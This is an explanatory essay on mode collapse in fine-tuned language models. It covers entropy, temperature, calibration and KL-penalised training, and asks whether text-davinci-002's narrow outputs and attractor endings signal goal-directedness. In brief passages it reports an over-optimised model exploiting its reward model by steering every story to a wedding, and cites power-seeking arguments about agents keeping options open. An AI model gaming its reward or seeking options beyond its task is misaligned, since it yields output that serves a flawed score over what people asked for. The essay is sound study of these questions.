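# Low output entropy, attractor states and goal-directedness in language models

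## Predictors, policies and what narrow output means

A large language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Developers first train this predictor on a vast collection of existing writing. To make products such as ChatGPT and Claude, they usually train it further into an assistant, whose output tends to be much less varied than the predictor's. If asked the same open question ten times, the assistant may give ten nearly identical answers. If asked repeatedly for a random number, it gives one number more often than the others. Researchers call it mode collapse when a model gives one or a few outputs where many would be fitting.

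In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), the pseudonymous researcher janus described an OpenAI model that returned to the same endings even after someone edited its text to push it elsewhere. Janus remarked that this looked more like a goal-directed agent than a text predictor, but added, "I do not yet know the significance of this observation." Whether the resemblance means anything depends on what narrow output is evidence of. Answering that requires a little probability and a rough idea of how these models are trained.

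### Tokens, entropy and temperature

The pieces of text, called tokens, may be words, parts of words or single characters. To write a passage, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, runs the model on the longer text, and repeats. The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given everything before it. Small differences in token probability compound quickly. If every token in a fifty-token answer has probability 0.99, that exact answer appears about 60% of the time, compared with about 0.5% of the time if every token has probability 0.90.

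Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is calculated as H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the options, and expressed in bits (or in nats, with natural logarithms). If four possible next tokens each have probability 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four options. If one token has probability 0.97 and the other three have 0.01 each, the entropy is only about 0.24 bits, and a guess of the most likely token will be right 97% of the time. The entropy of the distribution over the next token is called token entropy.

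Temperature is a setting that makes the distribution flatter or more peaked before the software draws a token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 2 the top option in the peaked example falls from 97% to about 77%, and at T = 0.5 it rises to 99.97%. At T = 0, by convention, the software always takes the top token. Temperature never changes the order of the options, and four equal options stay equal at any temperature above zero. Sharpening means moving probability towards the options that were already most likely, as a lower temperature does.

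Outcome entropy is often a better measure than token entropy. It is the uncertainty over where whole outputs end up, however they are phrased. Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", each a third of the time. There are about 1.6 bits of uncertainty in the wording, even though the answer is always the same. Conversely, a text can be nearly certain at most tokens and still branch at a few that determine the outcome. For this reason, Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field's use of entropy, distinguishes token entropy from the diversity of complete responses, and notes that low token entropy may reflect confident reasoning, premature collapse or overfitting.

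### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of existing text. Its score is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is small when that probability is high and becomes very large as it approaches zero.

Fine-tuning is any further training of a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to predict them, with the same log loss as before. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate outputs, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The language model then writes its own answers, the second model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reinforcement learning treats the language model as a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each action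 in each situation. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The policy is still the same network with the same kind of output, and calling it a policy does not by itself give it an aim.

The scoring model is a stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that chases its scores too far can produce nonsense that scores well. Developers often subtract a KL penalty from the score, which grows as the new model's distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), where P is the new distribution and Q the reference. It is zero when the two agree. If the reference had the flat distribution over four tokens and the new model has the peaked one, the divergence is about 1.76 bits. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,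 most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use such a penalty, but it is no longer universal in reinforcement learning for language models. *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course lists recent training recipes for models that use tools, including those of GLM-5 and Kimi K3, that drop it.

### Calibration, and when certainty is correct

A forecaster is calibrated if things it calls 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Log loss pushes a predictor towards calibration. Suppose that after a certain phrase, 60% of documents continue with "yes" and 40% with "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.97 bits per document. At 0.7 the loss is 1.00 bits, and at 0.99 it is 2.67 bits, because the model gives "no" a probability of only 0.01. The true frequency gives the lowest loss, so a good predictor's distribution should be exactly as spread out as the text's.

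Real base models are fairly well calibrated, at least on questions with checkable answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) measured calibration over the meaning of answers rather than their exact wording. They sampled many answers to each question, used another model to reduce each answer to a short form, and took the share of the most common short form as the model's confidence. This confidence closely matched accuracy when base models answered in a word or a sentence. The researchers argue that training should already have removed any systematic mismatch, because correcting it is an easy way to lower the loss. For example, a model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time could lower its loss by reducing its confidence. This argument only applies if the adjustment is easy to learn. When base models reasoned at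 length before answering, they were no longer well calibrated.

Open-ended text has no right answers to count, so *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) uses a different standard. A model is entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on human text, or roughly, if it is as uncertain when generating text as its accuracy at predicting human text warrants. Base models' entropy is too high by this standard. They learned from human text but must continue their own, and a single rare token can put them in a context unlike their training data, where their predictions are worse and more spread out. These errors accumulate as the text gets longer. Instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow requests) lowers entropy but raises log loss, and in the largest models tested it lowers entropy too far. The drop in entropy from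 base model to assistant is therefore partly a correction, and the base model's entropy slightly overstates how much the assistant should have kept.

Confidence in answers follows the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average and calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1%. Benchmark scoring may be part of the reason. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a confident guess can raise a model's score but never lower it.

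Low entropy is normal for most tokens, so it isn't suspicious in itself. After "2 + 2 =" the next token is almost always "4", and a good predictor should give it nearly all the probability. The same is true of "bright" after "Tyger Tyger, burning". The first half of a long word usually determines the second half. In the step-by-step reasoning that models write before an answer, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that just over half of all tokens had an entropy below 0.01 and only a fifth were above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens tended to come where the reasoning could go in different directions.

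Certainty would be odd when the outcome being predicted is uncertain. A roll of a fair die has an entropy of about 2.6 bits, so a model that reports a six nearly every time predicts dice badly, even if the sentence containing the number is fluent.

### Simulators and agents

The 2022 discussion drew on a view of base models as simulators. The training text came from an enormous number of writers, and a prompt seldom settles who is writing, in what sort of document, or what has happened so far. A good predictor therefore has to allow for all the plausible possibilities. On this view, each run fills in facts that the prompt left open, so two runs from one prompt can produce a news report and a short story. *Mysteries of mode collapse* compares the prompt to a window onto many possible worlds. The simulator may well write a character who schemes for a promotion, but the scheming is a trait of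 the character rather than the network, which will write the rival's part just as readily.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes an updated version of this picture, in which fine-tuning mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many that the base model can already produce. The paper also gives an example of a fine-tuned model still behaving like a predictor. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a line in a programming notebook and continued with closing brackets and file metadata.

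An agent, by contrast, chooses its actions for their effects. Marks and colleagues describe agency roughly as having preferences about future states, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred states. *Agents, Tools, and Simulators*, a 2025 essay, illustrates the difference with chess. One network learns to imitate grandmasters, and another learns to win through reinforcement, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did. Both play strong moves, and they may play the same ones in most positions. But where a grandmaster would probably blunder, the imitator should blunder too, while the network trained to win should not.

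Notice that how narrow each player's choice is does not enter into it. In a position with one legal move both have zero entropy.

### The inference in steps

Laid out in full, the argument from mode collapse to goals goes like this:

1. Fine-tuning narrows a model's outputs. Where the base model spread its probability over many fitting continuations, the tuned model puts nearly all of it on one or a few.
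2. Such narrowness resembles choosing. A predictor would have kept the other continuations open, so the tuned model must be picking.
3. Choosing implies a goal. The model picks that output because of where it leads.

Each step can fail while the others stand.

The first claim is empirical, and the evidence for it is more mixed than the anecdotes suggest. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a response to the 2022 post, reports cases in which models trained with RLHF had higher entropy than their base models, and more collapse in the model that had only supervised fine-tuning. The result also depends on what one measures, because a model can lose variety in its phrasing and keep it in its answers, or the reverse. *Generative AI mode collapse* gives one reason why mode collapse persists: users notice the better quality of each default answer at first use, but can see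 the loss of variety only across many outputs.

The second step fails whenever something other than choosing would produce the same narrow output. The clearest case is correct prediction of predictable text. Lower temperature and imitation of a narrow set of example answers can also narrow the output, as can a change of task. For example, a simulator that is 80% confident in a claim might, when asked whether it is true, write "yes" in four runs out of five and "no" in the fifth, as a crowd of people would. A useful assistant should write "probably" every time, which expresses its uncertainty better than the simulator's answers do, even though its outcome entropy is zero.

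These explanations do not fit every case. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises one of two tasks depending on a coin flip, and had the model continue the user's own sentence at the point where the coin lands. One task was a probability exercise, which the model tends to favour, and the other was a request for help with poisoning a city's water. The model assigned a probability of 88% to "heads", which led to the exercise, and 1% to "tails". The preference for the favoured task held across fifty variants with the tasks and the sides of the coin swapped around, while the base model mostly stayed near even odds. Lowering the temperature cannot produce this preference, because it leaves an even split even. The output narrows towards the word that leads to the favoured task, which is closer to choosing than a favourite random number is. It still does not show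 that the model has a goal, since training against harmful text could also have lowered the probability of words that lead up to it, without the model weighing any consequences.

The third step can fail because of that gap. Water running downhill ends up in the same valley from many starting points and flows around rocks, but as *Agents, Tools, and Simulators* observes, nobody needs to call it an agent, because it does nothing as a means to getting there. Software that always takes the top token also selects, in a sense, but has no stake in the result. Goals also don't require narrow output. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to play all three moves at random with equal probability, which gives an entropy of about 1.6 bits per throw, and anyone who favours one move will lose on average. Taricco describes a family of reinforcement learning methods that deliberately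 reward an agent both for doing its task and for keeping its entropy high.

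## The 2022 observations that raised the question

The suggestion that narrow output might be a sign of goals came from observations of one model, text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. *Mysteries of mode collapse* compares it with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. In the post, Janus tried a handful of prompts, looked at the probabilities of individual tokens and described what seemed odd, leaving hypotheses and proposed experiments for another draft. Such observations can show that a behaviour occurs, but they are weak evidence of how common it is or what causes it.

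### Stock answers

One prompt was the question "Are bugs real?" Davinci's continuations varied widely, but text-davinci-002, sampled at temperature 1, gave much the same reply each time, which was that there is no one definitive answer. Once the reply had begun, most of its tokens had very high probabilities, often above 99%. "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same template.

Janus's first guess was overfitting. The fine-tuning data probably contained even-handed answers to controversial questions, and a question about whether something is real may have been similar enough to trigger one. A reader later checked the probabilities for the bare question and found a less extreme picture. The start of the answer was quite uncertain, although the text that followed each possible start was nearly certain. The first word was "Yes" with 38% probability, "There" with 36%, and the start of "Bugs are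 real" with 12%. Only "There" usually led to the evasive template, and even that version often went on to say that bugs are real in every sense of the word.

The second example was harder to explain by overfitting. Janus asked for a greentext, a story told in short first-person lines, a form that comes from the forum 4chan. The narrator was a lawyer whom LaMDA, a Google chatbot, had hired through the engineer Blake Lemoine. In nearly every sample, the narrator left soon after the story began. Restarting from a slightly later point gave the same ending, with small differences such as whether a Google employee was disappointed or relieved. Stories like this are probably rare in data for teaching a model to follow instructions. Janus concluded that the narrowing had spread to unfamiliar kinds of text.

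At this point in the post, janus tentatively compared the model to a "coherent goal-directed agent more than a simulator", because it put almost all its probability on one specific outcome. It gave almost none to the many other continuations that would have fitted the prompt, including many that would have been just as accurate and harmless. The remark applies only to prompts that cause mode collapse. janus did not propose a goal that would explain the examples, and it is hard to think of one that a lawyer's early exit would serve.

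### The favourite number

Janus also asked both models for a random integer between 0 and 100. An even spread would give each number a probability of about 1%. Davinci's spread was fairly even, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. Small changes to the prompt's wording usually didn't change text-davinci-002's most likely number but could reorder the others. A completely different prompt often did change the most likely number. It was usually 97, 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to about 70%.

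People favour some numbers too, so a model that predicts what a person would say should not give every number the same probability. To rule this out, janus wrote prompts in which the speaker only reports the result of a fair die. Text-davinci-002 still favoured the highest number, and a reader who repeated the test with a six-sided die found that it gave the six a probability of more than 73%. If the model gave the six 73% and split the rest evenly, its average log loss on a fair die would be about 3.6 bits per roll, one bit more than if it gave each face the same probability.

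The bias mostly went away when the prompt imitated a Python interpreter printing a random number. In this format, text-davinci-002's distribution was flatter than davinci's, though not as flat as that of code-davinci-002, a related OpenAI model. Putting the same code inside a chat brought much of the bias back. Fine-tuning had therefore not destroyed the model's ability to spread its probability evenly. The preference for 97 is also hard to interpret as an aim, because it fades when the same request is written as code.

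Something similar happened with descriptions of letters. Riley Goodside, who was known for experiments with prompts, had asked GPT-3 what various letters look like and received wrong answers assembled from the same few rectangles and lines. Janus suspected that the model was text-davinci-002 and gave it a prompt containing several descriptions, each with a different approach. The model then produced fairly accurate descriptions, which showed that it had knowledge of the letters that its stock phrases had obscured.

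Janus found that on some other prompts, text-davinci-002 gave varied continuations much like a base model's. Collapse was most likely when the prompt was a question or an instruction, and when the model could plausibly copy something from earlier in the text. For example, when given a summary of a story and asked for the story, it tended to repeat the summary nearly word for word. Not every case fit either pattern, and the story about LaMDA's lawyer is one exception.

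### Turning up the temperature

When janus described these results, some people replied that fine-tuning had only lowered the model's effective temperature. If so, sampling at a higher temperature would restore the base model's distribution exactly. For example, if fine-tuning had the same effect as sampling the base model at temperature 0.5, which squares every probability and rescales, then sampling the fine-tuned model at temperature 2 would reverse it by taking square roots and rescaling.

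Janus tried raising the sampling temperature on the question about bugs. At 1.4, little changed. At 1.9, the samples quickly became incoherent, but they still followed the template up to the first nonsensical token. No setting in between restored the variety of the base model.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one token has a probability of 99%, ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01%. At temperature 1.4, the top token still has about 91%. At 1.9, it has about 39%, the nonsensical tokens have 51%, and the sensible alternatives have only 10%. The nonsensical tokens gain the most from the flattening because there are so many of them. Janus considered cutting the probability of any extremely likely token instead, but this would also affect tokens that ought to be extremely likely.

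The random numbers are a second reason to reject a pure change of temperature, which can never alter the order of the options. Text-davinci-002's ranking of the numbers appeared unrelated to davinci's, except that 42 was often high in both. OpenAI probably didn't fine-tune text-davinci-002 from davinci, so this comparison could have been misleading. Code-davinci-002 is the likelier starting point, but its rankings were typically close to davinci's and just as unlike text-davinci-002's.

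Later models seem to have the same problem. According to *Generative AI mode collapse*, raising the temperature no longer produces usefully different answers from models with this kind of fine-tuning, which makes it harder to find a correct answer by drawing many samples. Fine-tuning could still mostly sharpen the distribution while also reordering some of it.

### Edits that did not last

The behaviour most like an agent's was the text's recovery from edits. Janus had text-davinci-002 answer a variant of the question about bugs at temperature 0. The answer ended by leaving each individual to decide whether bugs are real. Janus then changed some words near the start and let the model continue from there.

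In the first edit, janus replaced one word of the opening sentence with "bugs". The model changed the next few words to fit, then reached almost the same closing sentence. A larger edit inserted the claim that people who think bugs are real "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model continued sensibly from this too, and ended with exactly the original closing sentence. It reached a different conclusion, that bugs are probably real, only after several more attempts, and even then it gave most of its tokens high probabilities.

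Janus called such endings attractors, a term from dynamical systems theory for states that a process reaches from many starting points and returns to after a disturbance. Janus did not find similar attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures, but the post does not include those trials.

The recovery is less surprising given that each edit left the original question and the beginning of a hedging answer in place. Short essays that begin by saying there is no one answer usually end that way too. At temperature 0, there is also no randomness to change the direction of the text. A predictor with one dominant template for this sort of essay would return to it even if it had no goal.

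A reader of the post pointed out that text-davinci-002 didn't argue for a conclusion in the bug essays, or repair its argument when an edit made the conclusion harder to defend. In each version, one sentence gave a view, the next gave the opposite view, and the last left the matter open regardless of the first two. A writer steering towards a conclusion would have argued for it and made those repairs before reaching it.

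### The wedding parties

Janus also gave a secondhand example from Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI. While Christiano was there, researchers trained a GPT model using a reward model (the scoring model in RLHF) that gave high scores to text with positive sentiment, and they accidentally trained the GPT model for too long. Whatever prompt they gave it, the story ended up at a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but in at least one case the model ended its story with a section break and began an unrelated one about a wedding.

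Janus thought the section break might be a case of keeping options open. Existing text limits what can plausibly come next, and a break removes most of those limits. Alex Turner and colleagues had argued in their work on power-seeking that agents with very different goals will often move towards states from which many outcomes are still reachable, because such states are useful for most goals. Janus predicted that if the model was doing this, it would use section breaks more often when a prompt offered no short and believable route to a wedding, and that further training would make them more common. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI never investigated.

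Ordinary reinforcement could also produce these section breaks. Fiction contains many of them, so a model trained on it will sometimes write one by chance. If a story that broke off and restarted at a wedding received a high score, training would make breaks more likely in similar places, without the model ever having to compare its options. Janus's first prediction does not distinguish between the two explanations, since training would also favour breaks most where the story had no smoother way to reach a wedding.

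Christiano attributed the weddings to the reward model. It classified sentiment poorly and was probably more confident in rating weddings as positive than other happy events, so a wedding scored best however the story began. Text-davinci-002, in contrast, had learned to give answers that suit the user's request, and the best answer varies with the request, which would explain why it had a different attractor for each sort of prompt. Janus suggested instead that separate attractors merge into one as training against a reward model continues.

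The anecdote has no transcripts or counts, and the researchers had only tried prompts from a collection of fiction. It is still the closest of the 2022 examples to the pursuit of a goal, because training had rewarded an identifiable outcome and the model reached it by a different route from each starting point. The ending of the bug essays had no known reward, and the model took few steps to reach it.

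### The correction

Janus originally called the post *Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF*. Many people at the time believed that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, because OpenAI described it as an InstructGPT model and the InstructGPT paper is about RLHF. After several sources whom janus considered credible said this was wrong, janus changed the title and added a correction at the top. OpenAI published the details in late November 2022. It had used supervised fine-tuning on answers written by people and on outputs from its own models that human raters had scored seven out of seven.

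In the correction, janus explained why the mistake had been so convincing. Log loss favours calibration, while reinforcement learning is known to reduce entropy, so a model that was certain without good reason looked like a product of reinforcement learning. The attractors strengthened this impression because they suggested that training had scored whole outputs, not just individual tokens.

The correction undermines the inference that a model with narrow output was trained with reinforcement learning and is therefore probably an agent. Janus had observed text-davinci-002 closely for months and still inferred the wrong training method from its behaviour. If supervised fine-tuning can give a model a favourite number and a stock ending, then finding them in another model is not good evidence of reinforcement learning. Any reasons to expect agency from reinforcement learning therefore do not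 automatically apply to every model with narrow output.

The correction does not rule out that reinforcement learning influenced text-davinci-002. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, said that the rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF and already had these habits, text-davinci-002 could have learned the habits from their outputs. Collecting outputs and training only on the top-rated ones is also much like one round of reinforcement learning in which a top rating earns a reward of one and anything else earns zero.

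RLHF can cause collapse when developers over-optimise a model against its reward model. Besides the weddings, janus's post includes samples from a summarisation model that OpenAI had deliberately over-optimised in this way. It summarised nearly every request for advice using one template, with recurring misspellings such as "postponees".

### The comparison with text-davinci-003

Soon after the post appeared, OpenAI released text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF. This let researchers at Conjecture, the AI safety company that had published janus's post, compare the two kinds of fine-tuning. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, they report that text-davinci-003 did not share the preference for 97 on janus's original prompt. They then measured entropy over the numbers on four prompts, two of janus's and two of their own, and found that the base model's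 entropy was not consistently higher than that of the fine-tuned models.

They also gave the story about LaMDA's lawyer to davinci, the original GPT-3, at temperature 0.3. The narrator left in six of ten continuations, and three others got stuck repeating the same few lines. At least at a low temperature, davinci evidently also tended to produce the ending that janus had found strange in text-davinci-002.

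The number experiments are less convincing than they sound because they used only four prompts, and both of the new ones imitated a computer session in which a program prints a random number. Janus had already found that a Python session made text-davinci-002's distribution relatively flat, so these prompts were unlikely to show a collapse in any model. OpenAI's interface also did not return probabilities for all the tokens, so the researchers could not calculate the entropies exactly and added bars showing how high they might be.

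The researchers had also started with the wrong base model, davinci. On another prompt, it appeared to have the lowest entropy of all the models, which would have been a striking reversal. Readers then told them that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both came from code-davinci-002. When they switched to code-davinci-002, they no longer found a prompt on which the base model's entropy was clearly the lowest. Text-davinci-002 also seemed not to answer the earlier prompt with a number, which weakened the result further.

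The researchers attributed their results to the KL penalty in RLHF. The penalty keeps the fine-tuned model's distribution close to the base model's, which limits how much its entropy can change. Supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. They conceded that the limit might be too loose to matter in practice. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report later showed that the RLHF version of the model was less well calibrated than its base model, and they acknowledged this as a case of RLHF lowering entropy. They still maintained that mode collapse is less clear-cut than people assumed, and that they knew of no strong argument for why RLHF should cause more of it than other fine-tuning.

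The writer Gwern Branwen objected that texts can end up alike in ways that token entropy misses. Gwern later attributed mode collapse to both RLHF and instruction tuning in *Generative AI mode collapse*. Its examples include models that refuse to write poetry without rhymes and gradually steer unrhymed poems into rhyme, which a measurement of how evenly a model picks numbers would not detect.

### Cooler sampling or a single character

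Christiano thought that janus had mostly described fine-tuning working as intended. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to carry out the user's request as well as possible, which is a different task from sampling from many possible worlds. In Christiano's view, a large part of what a model learns in fine-tuning is to give its temperature 0 answer wherever it can, because that answer is the most likely to be correct or reasonable. This would explain the collapse on unfamiliar prompts. A model computes a raw score for every token before converting the scores into probabilities, and scaling up all the scores by the same factor has the same effect as lowering the temperature. That change would affect a story about a chatbot's lawyer as readily as a factual question.

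Christiano did not claim that this was a complete explanation, since text-davinci-002 avoided some of the faults that models show at temperature 0. The lawyer story fits this account well. At low temperature, the base model often ended it in the same way, and it also fell into repetition that a better model should avoid. The random numbers fit less well, because their order changed. Christiano's separate explanation for these was that a reward model scores one answer at a time, so it cannot prefer a varied set of answers to a single number repeated forever. Christiano also accepted that the loss of variety has drawbacks, such as when a user wants several drafts to choose from, and suggested that OpenAI offer both kinds of model.

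The researcher Xuan proposed a different account, in which a language model is a mixture of speakers with different conversational goals. The probability of a text is then a weighted sum:

P(text | prompt) = Σ P(speaker | prompt) × P(text | speaker, prompt)

A base model spreads probability over many different speakers. Human raters score answers on a single scale of how good they are, so fine-tuning shifts probability towards the few speakers who score well. The model then produces less gibberish, but it also loses much of the range of aims that real people have.

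Gwern agreed and added that RLHF removes the model's uncertainty about who is speaking, because the speaker is now always the same character, a composite of the raters' preferences. Gwern described this character as a clerk who follows instructions well but is dull and evasive.

This can explain a change in the ranking of answers, which lowering the temperature cannot. If a hundred people each always name their own favourite number, a person picked at random will give an unpredictable answer. If only one of them is left, the answer is always the same, and it need not have been popular in the group. Another reader doubted that this explains the preference for 97, since no conversational goal makes 97 a better random number than 96. The objection is fair if the speakers differ only in their goals, but weaker if they also have arbitrary habits.

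Gwern's version could also explain why the Python prompt worked. A Python interpreter behaves the same way whoever is using it, so its random numbers should stay random even if the model settles on one user. By the same reasoning, rolls of a fair die should stay random too, since the result doesn't depend on who reports it, but text-davinci-002 strongly favoured six.

Neither account requires the network to seek an outcome. If Gwern is right, janus was also right in a sense, because a model that always plays one character will seem more like a person with settled habits than a base model does. But the character could keep choosing the same number and ending essays the same way without caring about either.

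Gwern suggested a remedy that would also help to test the idea. During training, developers could label each rating with the number of the rater who gave it. With a hundred raters, they could then ask the model to answer as rater 101, rater 102, and so on. A model that had learned how much raters differ should pick a random number afresh for each new rater. If it still answered 97 for all of them, having settled on one character could not fully explain the collapse.

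## How training objectives narrow a model's outputs

Much of the argument about text-davinci-002 was over what kind of training narrows a model's outputs. Part of the answer can be worked out mathematically from the training objective, which assigns a score to every possible distribution over outputs. Perfect training would produce the distribution with the best score. Real training usually stops before reaching that distribution, but it still pushes the model in that direction.

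### The best distribution for each objective

Suppose a question has three possible answers, A, B and C. In the training text, A follows the question 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. This distribution has an entropy of 1.49 bits.

As with "yes" and "no" earlier, log loss is lowest when the model gives the answers exactly these probabilities. The average loss is the entropy of the true distribution plus the KL divergence of the true distribution from the model's distribution, and only the divergence depends on the model.

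Now suppose the developers instead give the model one point each time its answer matches the text. Always answering A scores 0.5 points on average, while giving each answer as often as it occurs scores only 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. The highest-scoring model therefore always answers A, only because A is the most common answer, and its output has zero entropy even though its whole task is prediction.

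Reinforcement learning trains a model to maximize expected reward, Σ π(y) r(y), where π(y) is the policy's probability of output y and r(y) is its reward. Because this is an average of the rewards, it is highest when all the probability is on the outputs with the highest reward. If output C earns 1 and all others earn 0, the best policy always answers C, however rare C was in the training text. If several outputs tie for the highest reward, every way of dividing the probability among them gives the same expected reward, so the objective doesn't determine whether the policy collapses onto one of them.

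Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a better reward function would not prevent this narrowing. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the model had tried every possible text, the best policy would still produce only the top-scoring text. They concede that someone who wants a translation may care only about the best one. But a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and the single most likely output is often poor.

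### Adding a KL penalty

The KL penalty changes the optimum. With a reference model π_ref and a coefficient β that sets the size of the penalty, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

with natural logarithms. Since r(y) is the same as β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the terms π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) do not add up to one. Call their total Z and divide by it to get a proper distribution, π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The objective becomes

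J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*).

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π\*, which multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

For the three answers, with the training text's distribution as the reference, the optima are:

| Objective | A | B | C | Entropy in bits |
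|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.49 |
| Accuracy of one guess | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected reward, where only C earns 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Same reward, KL penalty with β = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 1.27 |
| Same reward, KL penalty with β = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 | under 0.01 |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty rules out complete collapse. If the reference model gives every option some probability, so does the optimal policy. But when the penalty's weight, β, is small, some of those probabilities can be close to zero. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) consider two outputs that are equally likely at first and whose rewards differ by 0.1. At β = 0.001, a common setting, the output with the higher reward becomes e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³)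 times as likely as the other.

### One distribution from several processes

Raising the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the fourth power and rescaling them to add up to one gives about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. This lowers the entropy from 1.49 to 0.66 bits. At least three quite different processes produce this result.

Sampling at temperature 0.25 is one, because it raises each probability to the power 1/0.25 = 4.

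More evidence in the prompt can also narrow a perfect predictor's output. Suppose the prompt adds that four people answered the question independently and all gave the same answer. The probability that all four said A is 0.5⁴, and the probabilities for B and C are likewise their individual probabilities raised to the fourth power. Given that the four agreed, the predictor should give A a probability of 0.87.

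The distribution is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with β = 1 and a reward of r = 3 log π_ref, which is higher for answers that are more likely under the reference model. The optimum is π_ref × exp(3 log π_ref), which is again π_ref to the fourth power. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimum, so fixed rewards of 0 for A, −1.53 for B and −2.75 for C give the same distribution. A rater could have chosen those rewards for reasons unrelated to how common the answers are.

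The final probabilities alone do not show which of these happened, but changing the question can separate some of them. If a new wording made the reference model evenly split between the answers, a low temperature would leave it evenly split, and so would the news that four people agreed. The fixed rewards would still produce 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. However, this test only detects a preference that the reference model lacked, and supervised fine-tuning on examples that favour A could create the same preference without any reward.

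### Training as Bayesian inference

The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues treat it as an actual Bayesian update, in which the reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence, and π\* is the posterior, or updated belief. Since maximising J amounts to minimising the divergence from π\*, they describe training with a KL penalty as variational inference, a standard method of approximating a posterior by adjusting a distribution until it is as close as possible.

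This view usefully separates the distribution developers want from the method they use to reach it. Suppose they want a model's usual text without curse words. The target distribution gives zero probability to any text that contains one and rescales the rest. Developers could train the model towards this target, or they could leave it unchanged and use software to discard any text with a curse word and sample again. If both methods worked perfectly, they would produce the same distribution of outputs, but the second would leave the network with no learned tendency to avoid curse words.

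Korbak and colleagues also argue that RLHF succeeds because of the KL penalty. Maximising reward without it makes models degenerate, while other methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution work well without using reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models.

Developers can also use ordinary prediction to favour highly rated text. *Take 13*, an essay that presents this approach as preferable to RLHF for current language models, describes putting a human rating at the start of each training text. A model trained on this data with log loss learns what text with each rating is like, so it produces text like the highly rated examples when a prompt starts with a high rating. If highly rated texts resemble each other, the output will be narrow but still a calibrated prediction. OpenAI's training of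 text-davinci-002 was similar, except that it used only outputs with the best rating.

The match with Bayes' rule is exact only at the optimum. Developers often stop training earlier, so the result depends on which outputs the model happened to sample and how far each update moved it. Some training recipes leave the KL penalty out of the reward and instead limit the size of each update. Those limits keep a model close to its previous version, but many small steps can still take it far from the reference model. When β is very small, the formula still holds, but the prior hardly matters except between outputs with almost equal rewards. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward in RLHF experiments rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

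People also disagree about whether the prior's variety is worth keeping. One argument against keeping it is that a person who asks a question usually wants the answer that looks best, and developers who want ten different drafts could reward the model for variety directly. But staying close to human text also limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is a reason to keep the prior. Neither argument requires the model to have goals.

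### The reweighting factor as the agent

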